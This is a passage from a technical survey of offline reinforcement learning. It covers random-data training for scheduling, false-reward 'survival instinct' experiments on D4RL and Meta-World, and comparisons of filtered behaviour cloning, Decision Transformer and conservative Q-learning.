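Across the eight datasets, the rank correlation between SACo and the gap was −0.946, so broader data went with better schedules. The correlation between TQ and the gap was only 0.157 and not significant. Datasets that surrounded a near-optimal schedule more sparsely tended to have a larger gap, but that correlation (0.578) was not significant either. Eight datasets are a small sample, and the five random and noisy ones all have gaps between 10.45 and 10.97 per cent. Among the original four, the genetic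 algorithm's data had three times the coverage of the dispatching rules' data and much higher TQ, yet gave a slightly larger single-schedule gap.

The amount of random data mattered little above a low minimum. For problems with ten jobs and five machines, the gap on standard benchmarks was 11.8 per cent after training on five problems and 10.5 per cent after training on ten. Training on more than ten made no significant difference. Ten problems, with 100 schedules each and roughly 50 assignments per schedule, give about 50,000 transitions.

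Training on random data also worked well for the ordinary job-shop problem, where each operation has only one possible machine. On a standard benchmark, CDQAC's average single-schedule gap was 15.2 per cent, compared with 25.6 per cent for a previous offline method trained on near-optimal schedules and 18.2 per cent for DANIEL, an online method. These methods differ in more than their data, so the comparison shows that random data can be good enough but doesn't establish that it caused the improvement.

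### Do dense rewards and equal lengths explain the result?

Van Remmerden and colleagues argue that random data works here because scheduling has two unusual properties. First, the reward after each assignment is minus the amount it adds to the makespan so far, so an assignment that moves the end of the schedule from minute 40 to minute 47 earns −7. These rewards add up to minus the final makespan, so the learner receives frequent feedback about the true objective. Second, every schedule for a problem has the same number of decisions, so a random policy reaches the last decision just as an expert does.

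To test this explanation, they changed the training data for problems with ten jobs and five machines in three ways. With *early stopping*, each schedule had a 10 per cent chance of ending at every decision. The *flat reward* gave a penalty of 1 for any assignment that lengthened the schedule, however large the delay. The *final reward* gave feedback only when the schedule was complete. The table gives the gaps for single schedules.

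| Training data | Standard | Early stopping | Flat reward | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatching rules | 11.92 | 27.41 | 19.77 | 13.73 |
| Genetic algorithm | 11.94 | 38.04 | 17.60 | 12.87 |
| Rules and genetic algorithm | 11.94 | 33.78 | 17.74 | 12.89 |
| Random | 11.61 | 39.11 | 20.48 | 13.74 |

Random data went from best to worst under each change, as the researchers predicted. The evidence for their explanation is still weak, because random data led by only about 0.3 percentage points in the standard setting, with standard deviations of 0.4 to 0.5. When the policy kept the best of 100 schedules, dispatching rules and random data started with nearly equal gaps of 6.42 and 6.43 per cent. The final reward then raised the gap more for dispatching rules, to 7.85 per cent, than for random data, to 7.56 per cent.

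The early-stopping test also does not isolate the effect of equal trajectory length. With 50 decisions and a 10 per cent chance of ending at each one, only about 0.6 per cent of schedules reach the last decision, whichever method produced them. The test therefore shows that learning requires records of the later decisions. It does not reproduce the more common case where bad trajectories are shorter than good ones, which can itself bias a learner towards expert behaviour.

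The flat reward did harm because it changed the objective. It penalises one 50-minute delay less than two one-minute delays. Giving the true reward only at the end did much less harm, adding 0.9 to 2.1 points to the single-schedule gap. At this problem size, frequent feedback seems less important than a correct objective and data from the whole task.

### Why random data fails in a corridor

In many tasks, a random policy almost never reaches the later decisions. For example, an agent in a corridor with n positions might have two actions at each position. One moves it forward and the other ends the attempt, and the only reward is at the far end. A random attempt succeeds with probability 2^−n.

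| Correct steps needed | Chance that a random attempt succeeds | Expected successes in a million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 977 |
| 20 | 1 in about 1.05 million | about 1 |
| 30 | 1 in about 1.07 billion | about 0.001 |

In a corridor of 30 steps, a million random attempts would last about two steps each and produce two million transitions. These would cover both actions at about the first 20 positions, or roughly 40 distinct state-action pairs. Two million transitions from an expert would cover only 30 pairs, because the expert always moves forward. The random data would therefore score higher on SACo, even though it almost certainly contains no reward. The concentrability of the expert's policy is infinite for the random data, because that data doesn't include the last positions.

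The probabilities in scheduling are just as small. With two options at each of 50 decisions, a random policy would produce a particular schedule about once in 10^15 attempts. But the learner doesn't need that exact schedule, because every attempt finishes and has a makespan, so it can compare thousands of imperfect schedules and combine their better parts. In the corridor, by contrast, all failures have the same return, and none contains the final steps.

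The corridor also becomes much easier if mistakes are reversible. If the wrong action moves the agent back one position instead of ending the attempt, and has no effect at the start, a random agent needs 930 steps on average to reach the end of the 30-step corridor. A million steps would therefore include about a thousand arrivals. This suggests that random data is most likely to fail where an early mistake prevents the agent from seeing the rest of the task, as when a random player dies early in an Atari game.

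In the original corridor, adding one expert attempt to the million random ones would supply the missing forward steps and give the dataset a complete path to the reward. The number of distinct pairs would rise only from about 40 to about 50, and TQ only from 0 to about one in a million. The corridor is deterministic, so a learner that relies on this could follow the path after seeing it once, but one that penalises rare actions might still avoid it.

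## Experiments with false rewards

A policy that does well after training on a skewed log may have learned little from the rewards, because the data and the algorithm's pessimism can be enough to produce good behaviour. To test this, researchers keep the recorded states and actions, replace the rewards with false ones and train again. If the policy is still good, the true rewards cannot be the reason. Any drop in performance measures how much they contributed.

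*Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) reported that on many benchmarks, setting every reward to zero or another constant did no harm and sometimes helped. In a later version, *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), Shin, Dragan and Brown identified two exceptions: highly varied data and data from several tasks.

In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) ran a much larger test and offered an explanation. They used three false rewards: zero for every transition, a random number between 0 and 1, and the true reward with its sign reversed. They trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms. Three were conservative Q-learning (CQL), implicit Q-learning (IQL) and Decision Transformer, which predicts actions from a desired return. The other two, ATAC and PSPI, are practical algorithms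 related to the pessimistic search over value functions that Jiang and Xie analyse.

### Scores without the true reward

The main tests used three simulated robots from D4RL: Hopper, which has one leg, Walker2d, which has two, and HalfCheetah, which runs. An attempt with Hopper or Walker2d ends when the robot falls, while HalfCheetah attempts always last 1,000 steps. "Medium" data comes from a partly trained policy, "medium-replay" from that policy's training history, and "medium-expert" from a mixture of medium and expert policies. A score of 0 corresponds to a random policy and 100 to an expert. The table gives the scores for ATAC, with behavioural cloning (BC) for comparison.

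| Dataset | Data average | BC | True reward | Zero | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random | 1.2 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| Hopper, medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker2d, medium | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 40.7 | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
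| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 88.1 | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

On the medium Hopper data, training on any of the false rewards produced a better policy than BC or training on the true reward. The recorded attempts lasted 457 steps on average, but ATAC trained on zero rewards kept the robot upright for nearly all of the 1,000 steps allowed.

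Training with the true reward was clearly better on the medium-replay data, which is more varied. With reversed rewards, PSPI still kept Hopper upright for all 1,000 steps but scored only 31.0, compared with 101.4 with true rewards. Hopper's reward includes 1 point for each upright step, and 1,000 points equal about 31 on D4RL's scale, so the robot had apparently learned to stay upright without moving forward.

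On HalfCheetah, where attempts never end early, false rewards mostly gave policies no better than BC. On the medium-expert data, the policies ATAC learned from false rewards were much worse than BC. The expert data was an exception because nearly all the behaviour in it was good.

Li and colleagues also ran experiments on 15 robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark. For each task, they recorded 10 trajectories from a scripted policy and 100 from the same policy with random noise added to its actions. In peg insertion, ATAC succeeded in 82 per cent of attempts with the true reward and in 83 to 92 per cent with false ones, compared with 58 per cent for BC. In drawer opening, BC succeeded in 88 per cent of attempts, compared with 72 per cent for ATAC with the true reward and 35 to 69 per cent with false ones.

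### Why pessimism favours long runs

When a recording stops because the robot has fallen, the log contains no action for the next step. A pessimistic algorithm therefore gives the last state a low value, and its updates spread that low value to earlier states, even if every recorded reward is zero. Li and colleagues call the resulting tendency to stay within the data a "survival instinct", although it comes only from the value estimates.

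Suppose a mug task lasts ten steps. In 95 attempts, the gripper closes too high and tips the mug over, and the recording stops after three steps. In the other five, the gripper moves lower first, and the recording continues through all ten steps. All rewards are zero, and the algorithm subtracts a penalty K of 1 for every remaining step without data. The failing path then has a value of −7 and the successful one a value of 0. The learner therefore chooses the successful path, while a policy trained by behaviour cloning would choose the failing one 95 per cent of the time.

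A strong enough penalty can also overcome misleading rewards. If each step of the failing path earns 1 and each step of the successful path earns −1, the failing path has a value of 3 − 7K and the successful path has a value of −10. The learner chooses the successful path if K is greater than 13/7, or about 1.86.

Like the lower-confidence-bound rule, pessimistic value iteration (PEVI), which *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, also charges for recorded actions with few samples. In the version Li and colleagues use, the penalty is β/√n for an action with n records at that step. With zero rewards, β = 1 and K = 1, the example gives these values:

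| Successful attempts | Failed attempts | Value of successful path | Value of failing path | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95 | −4.47 | −7.31 | Success |
| 5 | 9,995 | −4.47 | −7.03 | Success |
| 2 | 98 | −7.07 | −7.30 | Success |
| 1 | 99 | −10.00 | −7.30 | Failure |

The number of successes matters much more here than their share of the data. Adding 9,900 failures does not change the choice, but cutting the successes from five to one does.

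Li and colleagues demonstrated the same effect in a small grid maze with a key to reach and lava to avoid. Their dataset had 100 identical episodes that reached the key and 400 identical ones that ended in the lava. BC followed the more common path into the lava and earned −1.19. PEVI reached the key and earned 0.92, the best possible return, with the true reward and with each of the three false ones. The test was easy because the data contained only two routes and only the good one lasted the full 20 steps. Li and colleagues also set the value of unrecorded states low enough to outweigh the penalties for small counts.

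### The condition on the data

To state the result in general, let μ(s, a) again be the share of the data that contains action a in state s. Define a cost c(s, a) that is 1 if μ(s, a) = 0 and 0 otherwise. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm, trained on a possibly false reward r̃, approximately solves a constrained problem:

maximise V_r̃(π) subject to V_c(π) ≤ 0

V_r̃(π) is the policy's expected discounted return under r̃, and V_c(π) is the expected discounted number of steps it spends outside the data. The algorithm in effect picks the policy with the highest return under r̃ among those that stay within the data.

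If all the policies that stay within the data are good, the choice among them hardly matters. Li and colleagues call this *positive data bias*. A dataset is 1/ε-positively biased for a set of rewards if, for every r̃ in the set and every δ ≥ 0, each policy π that solves the constrained problem to within δ satisfies

V_r(π*) − V_r(π) ≤ ε + O(δ)

Here r is the true reward, π* is the optimal policy, and O(δ) is a term that shrinks in proportion to δ. A smaller ε means a stronger bias.

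Their theorem bounds the learned policy's loss under the true reward by ε plus a remainder that shrinks as the pessimism and the dataset grow. It also bounds the probability that the policy leaves the data. The theorem requires finite concentrability for the optimal policy and some regularity conditions. Li and colleagues prove that ATAC, PSPI and the lower-confidence-bound algorithm of Rashidinejad and colleagues, among others, can be pessimistic enough with finitely many states and actions. They give no such proof for CQL or IQL.

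For tasks with a fixed number of steps, the condition holds if every full-length trajectory that data collection can produce is close to optimal, a property called *length bias*. Data from an optimal policy also satisfies the condition, because the only way to stay within the data is to follow that policy. But if an expert occasionally takes a very bad action, the condition can fail even though BC would do well, because a policy that always takes the bad action might also stay within the data.

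### How length can help or harm

With unlimited data, whether the condition holds depends on which behaviours the log contains, however rare they are. A log can satisfy it even if 99.9 per cent of attempts are short failures, but may not if just 0.1 per cent are full-length failures, because a policy could follow one of those to the end without leaving the data. If all rewards are zero, the objective does not distinguish that policy from a successful one.

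Failure can also score higher than success when failed attempts run longer. Suppose successful attempts at the ten-step mug task stop after four steps, while failed ones continue to the time limit. If success isn't logged as the end of the task, the successful path has six steps without data and a value of −6, while failure has a value of 0. Even a true reward of 1 for lifting the mug raises the successful path's value only to −5. The theory does not rule this out, because the data does not cover a successful policy for all ten steps.

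Marking success as a terminal state removes the penalty for the missing steps. Li and colleagues made this change to Meta-World, where every attempt originally lasted 500 steps and the data generally had no positive bias. In their version, an attempt ends with a terminal flag when the arm succeeds, and a failed attempt times out after 500 steps without the flag. The flag therefore still identifies successful attempts for the learner, even though the rewards are false.

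The discount factor determines how much a distant time-out affects the first action. Li and colleagues used γ = 0.998 for Meta-World, which gives a penalty 500 steps away a weight of 0.37 at the first step. With γ = 0.99, the value they used for D4RL, the weight would be 0.007.

A policy can sometimes stay within the data for a long time even if every recorded attempt was short. For example, if the log includes the gripper holding still at some position, a policy can repeat that action indefinitely. The theorem concerns how long a policy can stay within the data, and trajectory length is only an indication of this.

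Broad coverage has a drawback when the rewards are poor, because it gives the learner more ways to stay within the data without doing the task. Li and colleagues therefore question the common advice to make datasets as varied as possible. The noisy and random datasets that worked well in earlier experiments had rewards that distinguished good actions from bad ones.

### Weaknesses in the comparison

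For each dataset and type of reward, Li and colleagues tried up to four settings of each algorithm except Decision Transformer. They chose the best setting by testing the trained policies in the simulator, which scored them with the true reward. The policies trained on false rewards therefore benefited indirectly from the true reward, although the final scores came from ten new training runs.

For the D4RL runs with false rewards on Hopper and Walker2d, Li and colleagues also removed the transitions in which the robot fell, so that falling would not count as staying within the data. When they removed the same transitions but kept the true reward, ATAC's score on the random Hopper data rose from 5.6 to 18.8. Much of the apparent advantage of false rewards on that dataset therefore came from removing the falls.

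The change had the opposite effect on CQL. On the medium Walker2d data, it scored 81.4 with the true reward and 2.0 with zero rewards, but it also scored only 2.1 with the true reward once the falls were removed. CQL's collapse there is therefore weak evidence about its sensitivity to false rewards. Li and colleagues suggest that training became unstable without the terminal transitions.

Inaccurate rewards may have done harm in one later case. *DiWA* (2025) reports an attempt to train CQL on continuous recordings of a robot at play, with rewards from an image classifier. The classifier found 98 per cent of successes, but only 41 per cent of the moments it labelled as successes were correct. Every run diverged. The researchers blamed the false labels, the scarcity of successful behaviour and errors in the values of untried actions, but did not separate these causes. They had also cut the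 recordings into artificial episodes, so a longer episode was not necessarily a better one.

### Which benchmark results this affects

ATAC scored above 90 on the medium Hopper data with each false reward, so a high score there does not show that an algorithm can use rewards to find good behaviour. The same problem affects tests of substitute rewards. *From Novelty to Imitation* (2025), for example, derives rewards from a network's prediction errors and reports D4RL results competitive with methods that use the usual rewards. On datasets with a strong length bias, such a result would support the new rewards only if they also beat zero rewards under the same algorithm and tuning. Luo and colleagues' gains from learned penalty weights on simulated running and hopping could also come partly from longer survival.

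The finding does not undermine results where the true reward makes a large difference. On the HalfCheetah medium-expert data, ATAC scored 91.5 with the true reward and at most 46.4 with a false one, so it clearly used the rewards. Differences in trajectory length also cannot explain how the scheduling policies of van Remmerden and colleagues improved on random data, since their trajectories were equally long.

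Li and colleagues propose false-reward runs as a standard control, and estimate a dataset's bias as

best return / (best return − lowest return with the three false rewards)

They treat the bias as infinite when the lowest return is at least as high as the best. If we use D4RL scores as returns and take 100 as the best score, ATAC's results give a bias of about 11.8 for the medium Hopper data and 1.7 for the HalfCheetah medium-expert data. The estimate depends on the algorithm as well as the dataset, so a low value can also mean that the algorithm was not pessimistic enough or trained badly.

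## Comparisons of filtering, return conditioning and value learning

When the recorded returns are correct, a learner can use rare good trajectories in three ways. It can keep only the good trajectories and imitate them (filtering), train on every trajectory labelled with its return and then condition the policy on a high return (return conditioning), or learn values and use them to combine good parts of different trajectories (value learning). Filtering and return conditioning avoid the value estimates that cause extrapolation error, and in several comparisons they beat conservative Q-learning (CQL). However, both need complete good trajectories in the dataset, and neither distinguishes high returns due to good actions from those due to chance.

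### The three procedures

Filtered behaviour cloning (BC) imitates only the top k per cent of trajectories by return, or only the successful ones when outcomes are recorded as success or failure. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) groups it with return conditioning and advantage-weighted cloning because all three turn reinforcement learning into a form of imitation.

The best-known return-conditioned method is the Decision Transformer, which Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Decision Transformer*. It uses a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, and works as follows:

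1. For each recorded step, add up the rewards from that step to the end of the trajectory. This sum is the *return-to-go*.
2. Write the trajectory as a sequence of return-to-go, state and action, repeated for every step.
3. Train the network to predict each recorded action from the last K steps of the sequence, up to the current return-to-go and state.
4. To run the policy, supply a starting state and a target return. After each action, subtract the reward received from the target, then predict the next action.

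In the mug log, the return-to-go is 1 at every step of a successful attempt and 0 at every step of a failure. An engineer would condition the policy on a return-to-go of 1.

Value learning, as in CQL, learns from each transition separately, so a good transition can raise the values of earlier states even if the rest of its trajectory was poor.

### How conditioning reweights the data

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, work out what a return-conditioned policy learns with unlimited data and a flexible enough network. For a requested return g, Bayes' rule gives

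π(a | s, g) = μ(a | s) × P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

Here μ(a | s) is action a's share of the data in state s, as before. P(g | s, a) is the probability that a recorded trajectory earns g after action a in state s, and P(g | s) is that probability averaged over the recorded actions in s.

Suppose closing at 1 cm always lifts the mug, closing at 4 cm never does, and a share p of the attempts close at 1 cm. Conditioning on a return of 1 then gives closing at 1 cm a probability of p × 1/p = 1, whatever the value of p. Filtered BC learns the same policy because it keeps only the attempts with a return of 1.

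When outcomes are partly random, return conditioning depends on the share of good actions in the data. In an example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, the good action succeeds with probability 1 − ε and makes up a share ε of the data, while the bad action succeeds with probability ε and makes up the rest. With ε = 0.05, both actions produce the same number of successes, since 0.05 × 0.95 equals 0.95 × 0.05. A policy conditioned on success therefore chooses each action half the time and succeeds in 50 per cent of attempts, although always choosing the good action would give 95 per cent. If the good action's share falls to 1 per cent and the success rates stay the same, the policy chooses it only 16 per cent of the time, and more data in the same proportions would not help.

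The earlier log of 10,000 attempts has this problem too. It contains 400 successes at 1 cm and 949 at 4 cm. Filtered BC would therefore choose 1 cm only about 30 per cent of the time, while the lower-confidence-bound rule always chooses it.

The target return can also be too high. In the earlier example of a steady action that returns 0.6 and a gamble that returns 1 or 0, a target of 1 selects only the gamble. A target of 0.6 would fix this, but an engineer would have to know the right number in advance.

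### Conditions for return conditioning

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a guarantee for tasks with H steps and rewards between 0 and 1. It has three conditions:

- In every state, each action leads to one particular reward and next state, except with probability at most ε.
- From every starting state, at least a share α of the recorded trajectories earn the requested return.
- The target falls by exactly the reward received at each step.

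With unlimited data, the average shortfall from the requested return is then at most

ε(1/α + 2)H²

In a fully deterministic task ε is 0, so the bound is zero however small α is. With even a little randomness, the bound grows as trajectories with the requested return become rarer. With ten steps and ε = 0.0001, the bound is 0.22 when 5 per cent of trajectories reach that return. When only 0.1 per cent do, it is 10.02, which guarantees nothing because it exceeds the highest possible return.

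With finite data, the learner also needs enough trajectories at that return. For filtered BC in a deterministic task, the sampling error in the bound depends on the number of trajectories kept, not on their share of the dataset, but that number can still be tiny. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a deterministic task with four states and two actions in each, where the better first move can be identified only from returns above H/2. At most one trajectory in 10^(H/2) earns such a return, which is one in ten billion when the horizon H is 20 steps. A value learner needs only data that covers the eight state-action pairs.

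The achieved return may also differ from the requested one. Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, extended the near-determinism condition to continuous rewards. They also tested transformers that receive targets for both reward and safety costs, and found that actual costs could be well above or below the target.

### Why conditioning cannot stitch

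In an example maze, the agent receives a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches the goal, and attempts last at most ten steps. The log has two trajectories, both starting at S. One takes a five-step detour to a junction M and then one step to the goal, for a return of −6. The other goes straight to M in two steps and waits there until the attempt ends, for a return of −10. Following the second trajectory to M and then the first to the goal would take three steps, for a return of −3.

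| Method | Choice at S | Choice at M | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered BC, best trajectory kept | Detour | Go to the goal | −6 |
| Conditioning on −6 | Detour | Go to the goal | −6 |
| Conditioning on −10 | Direct route | Wait | −10 |
| Conditioning on −3 | No matching data | Depends on the network | Unknown |
| Ideal value learning | Direct route | Go to the goal | −3 |

When the policy is conditioned on a return of −10, the target has risen to −8 by M, which matches only the trajectory that waited. Value learning gives the last step from M a value of −1 and passes this back along the direct route, making that route worth −3 at S, compared with −6 for the detour. The direct route's own bad ending does not affect the result.

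A network given an unseen return still outputs an action, and sometimes a good one. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this with a point moving around a wall. When all the trajectories from the start led towards states from which other trajectories reached the goal, a simple return-conditioned network did almost as well as the value learners, because it followed the usual behaviour until the return became informative. The Decision Transformer failed completely because it also conditions on the history, and no recorded trajectory with that history went on to the goal. When the researchers added trajectories that left the start in another direction, the simple network failed too.

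*Free from Bellman Completeness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) proves that return conditioning can fail to stitch even in deterministic tasks where the data contains every state-action pair. The paper also tests the methods in a maze much like the one above, with equal numbers of detours and direct but unfinished routes. The best recorded return was 71.8. The Decision Transformer scored 57.2 and filtered BC 54.0, but CQL, which can stitch in theory, scored only 34.8, with a standard deviation of 24.9 across training runs.

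A method that trained a return-conditioned policy on simulated, stitched trajectories scored 91.5. To generate them, it learned a model of the maze and a copy of the behaviour policy, ran the copy in the model, and kept only trajectories with a higher predicted return than any in the log. Zhou and colleagues suggest that CQL performed poorly because its network did not satisfy Bellman completeness. They construct tasks where a two-layer value network must grow with the number of states to satisfy this condition, while a return-conditioned policy network can stay small.

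Value learning did better than return conditioning in standard mazes. In *When Should We Prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues, 2023), CQL scored 71.3 in the smallest AntMaze, against 66.7 for the Decision Transformer, and 19.9 against 6.7 in another maze with sparse rewards.

### More successes at the same share

In one experiment, Chen and colleagues varied the amount of good data while its share of the dataset stayed roughly constant. The agent had to pick up a key in one room, cross an empty room and reach a door in a third, where it earned a reward only if it had taken the key. All the data came from random actions, which succeeded 3.1 per cent of the time, so 1,000 trajectories should contain about 31 successes and 10,000 should contain about 310.

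| Method | 1,000 trajectories | 10,000 trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| BC | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| CQL | 13.1% | 13.3% |
| Filtered BC, successes only | 69.9% | 95.1% |
| Decision Transformer | 71.8% | 94.6% |

The number of successes clearly mattered for filtered BC and the Decision Transformer, and both did well even when successes made up only 3 per cent of the data. BC did not improve when given ten times as much data with the same proportion of successes. Chen and colleagues attribute CQL's poor result to its failure to propagate values effectively over the long delay between taking the key and receiving the reward.

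Filtered BC and the Decision Transformer score almost equally, so the transformer may simply be imitating the best part of the data. Chen and colleagues tested this with *percentile BC*, which clones only the top X per cent of recorded steps, ranked by the return of their trajectory. Across eight datasets of simulated locomotion and reaching, cloning the top 10 per cent gave an average score of 56.7, compared with 39.5 for cloning everything. The Decision Transformer's scores average about 55 (the paper prints 56.1). It did about as well as the best filter without a chosen percentage, whereas choosing X for percentile BC required test runs in the environment.

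Filtering did badly when data was scarce. For four Atari games, the dataset held 500,000 transitions, so keeping the top 10 per cent left only 50,000. The scores below are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and a professional player gets 100.

| Game | BC, top 10% | BC, all data | Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 28.5 | 138.9 | 267.5 |
| Qbert | 6.6 | 17.3 | 15.4 |
| Pong | 2.5 | 85.2 | 106.1 |
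| Seaquest | 1.1 | 2.1 | 2.5 |

Even plain BC did better when its training data included the lower-return trajectories. They probably helped the network learn to interpret the screen, and many of their individual actions may have been good.

### Adding worse trajectories to a fixed set of good ones

Bhargava and colleagues sorted the D4RL locomotion trajectories by return and trained on the best X per cent for increasing X. Raising X adds worse trajectories while keeping all the better ones, so it lowers the share of good data without reducing its amount.

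With the original rewards at every step, CQL reached its peak score when trained on about the best 5 per cent of the data, and the Decision Transformer on about the best 20 per cent. On the medium-replay data, which records a policy's training history, CQL's score fell as X rose from 20 to 80 per cent. BC's score fell sharply, while the Decision Transformer's never fell. Bhargava and colleagues suggest that CQL declined because the behaviour policy moved further from the best policy and because high-return states received fewer updates. Both would be effects of the falling share of good data, but the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

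The Decision Transformer and CQL were also trained on only the worst X per cent of trajectories. On medium-replay data, the Decision Transformer learned 33 per cent faster than CQL on average. On medium-expert data, where the worst trajectories are much better, the two learned at similar speeds.

Another test doubled the size of each dataset by adding random data. In half the runs, this data came from a random policy that began at the starting states. In the others, it came from following a trained Decision Transformer for several steps and then taking one random action, which put the poor actions closer to the goal. On average, CQL and the Decision Transformer each lost less than 10 per cent of their score, and BC generally lost the most. But CQL's results varied widely. With skilled human demonstrations, its performance fell by nearly 100 per cent on one robot task and nearly doubled on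 another.

A further test added noise to the actions of already trained policies. With medium-expert data and moderate noise, all three methods degraded by a similar amount, but with medium-replay data and stronger noise, CQL degraded least. The training data came from deterministic tasks, so the Decision Transformer did not learn from returns that were due to luck. The test therefore provides little evidence about the failures that Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe.

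### The case for a simple filter

Bhargava and colleagues concluded that the Decision Transformer was the best choice for sparse rewards and low-quality data, but the BC in their baseline comparison was unfiltered. In *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Omori, Dong and Ross (2025) repeated the comparison using filtered BC with a small ordinary network, and also trained the Decision Transformer on the filtered data.

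Two of the tasks use a simulated robot arm and data from agents at different stages of training. Lift requires the arm to raise a cube, and 244 of the 1,500 recorded attempts succeeded. Can requires it to move objects from a bin to their containers, and 716 of the 3,900 recorded attempts succeeded. BC succeeded in 46 per cent of test attempts on Lift and 45 per cent on Can. Filtered BC, trained only on the successful recorded attempts, reached 94 per cent on Lift and 84 per cent on Can. CQL reached 60 per cent on Lift and 0 per cent on Can.

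The other nine datasets come from D4RL locomotion. Omori and colleagues moved all the reward in each trajectory to its last step, as Bhargava and colleagues had done. The filter kept the top 10 per cent of trajectories by return.

| Method | Robot success, average of two tasks | Locomotion score, average of nine datasets |
|---|---|---|
| BC | 0.45 | 38.7 |
| CQL | 0.30 | 40.8 |
| Decision Transformer | 0.86 | 75.4 |
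| Filtered BC | 0.89 | 78.2 |
| Filtered Decision Transformer | 0.91 | 72.9 |

Filtered BC beat the Decision Transformer on seven of the nine locomotion datasets, with about half as many parameters and a third of the training time, though many of the differences are small compared with the variation between training runs. Its gain over plain BC is much clearer. On HalfCheetah's medium-replay data, filtering raised BC's score from 9.8 to 41.8. Every HalfCheetah attempt lasts equally long, so this gain cannot come from selecting attempts that survived longer.

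Omori and colleagues suggest that the results are similar because, when the return is simply success or failure, the return label and the filter both identify which trajectories are good. An earlier test by Bhargava and colleagues supports this. With sparse rewards, removing the return label cut the transformer's success rate from 96 to 78 per cent on Lift and from 93 to 49 per cent on Can. The label therefore accounted for much of the transformer's advantage over plain BC.

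The results are weaker evidence against value learning, because moving the reward to the last step can make it depend on earlier events that the state does not record, which breaks an assumption behind CQL. With the original rewards, Bhargava and colleagues measured an average of 83.6 for CQL on the same nine datasets, above the 78.2 for filtered BC. The timing of the rewards would not affect filtered BC's score, because the filter uses only their total.

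### Do the poor trajectories add anything?

Filtering lowered the Decision Transformer's locomotion average from 75.4 to 72.9, which Omori and colleagues take as a sign that the model can learn from low-quality trajectories too. This evidence is weak because most of the fall comes from HalfCheetah's medium-expert data, where the score dropped from 93.7 to 78.2 with a standard deviation of 20.4. Without that dataset, the average difference is less than one point. Filtering raised the score on Hopper's medium-replay data from 71.6 to 82.7, and the average on the robot tasks from 0.86 to 0.91.

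The Atari results are stronger evidence that lower-return trajectories can help, although they concern small datasets with image inputs. The Lift and Can logs contain hundreds of successes and describe the state with about 20 numbers, so a network can learn the task from the successes alone. They are also only moderately skewed, with success rates of 16 and 18 per cent. At a 1 per cent success rate, a log the size of Lift's would contain only 15 successful trajectories to clone.

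### When filtering must fail

A single return threshold can remove all the data for some parts of the task. If mugs on the far side of a table are harder to lift, the top 10 per cent of attempts may include none with those mugs, and the policy would then have no examples for those starting positions. Brandfonbrener and colleagues' guarantee for filtered BC therefore requires the kept trajectories to cover every starting state. Ranking attempts separately within each part would help, as long as each has some successes.

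Filtering also fails when no recorded trajectory completes the whole task. Zhou and colleagues tested this with three simulated robot tasks, each in two phases, such as opening a drawer and then grasping the object inside. Some trajectories contained only the first phase, and the rest started with that phase already complete and contained only the second. Only the second phase earned a reward, so a filter that kept only successful trajectories would remove every example of the first phase.

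The table compares their results with the success rate expected from copying both phases in sequence, calculated by multiplying each phase's approximate success rate in the data.

| Task | Product of the two phases | BC | CQL | Decision Transformer | Simulated stitching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Closed drawer | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.51 |
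| Blocked drawer | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0 | 0.68 |

In the two drawer tasks, plain BC came close to the product and beat CQL. It did this without using returns, because copying the usual behaviour in the first phase led to the states where the second phase began. The Decision Transformer never succeeded. If the log had contained no second phase, none of these methods would have had an example of finishing the task. *Physical AI* (2026) notes the same limit for value learning in general, whether it relies on penalties, on recorded actions alone or on larger sequence models.

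## Imitation from unequal demonstrations, without rewards

Filtering, return conditioning and value learning all need a record of how well each attempt went, which many collections of demonstrations lack. Without rewards, the mug log doesn't show that the five attempts at 1 cm succeeded. Behavioural cloning (BC) will reproduce this less common behaviour 5 per cent of the time, so its average return will match the log's. To do better, a learner needs some other information about which actions are good.

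### A few labelled experts beside a large unlabelled log

Often someone can vouch for a handful of demonstrations even though nobody has graded the rest. The learner then has a small expert set and a large supplementary set of unknown quality. Fan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations via Meta-Learning An Action Ranker*, describe a family of methods that turn this into weights for cloning. All of them minimise the average of

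−w(s, a) log π(a|s)

over the recorded pairs, where w(s, a) is the weight of a pair. Setting every weight to 1 gives ordinary BC.

DemoDICE and DWBC, both from 2022, and ISW-BC, from 2023, derive the weights with the help of a *discriminator*. This is a classifier that learns to output 1 for pairs from the expert set and 0 for pairs from the supplementary set. DWBC also feeds information about the current policy into the classifier's training. In the basic version, where the classifier sees equal numbers of pairs from the two sets, its best possible output is

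d(s, a) = e(s, a) / ( e(s, a) + u(s, a) )

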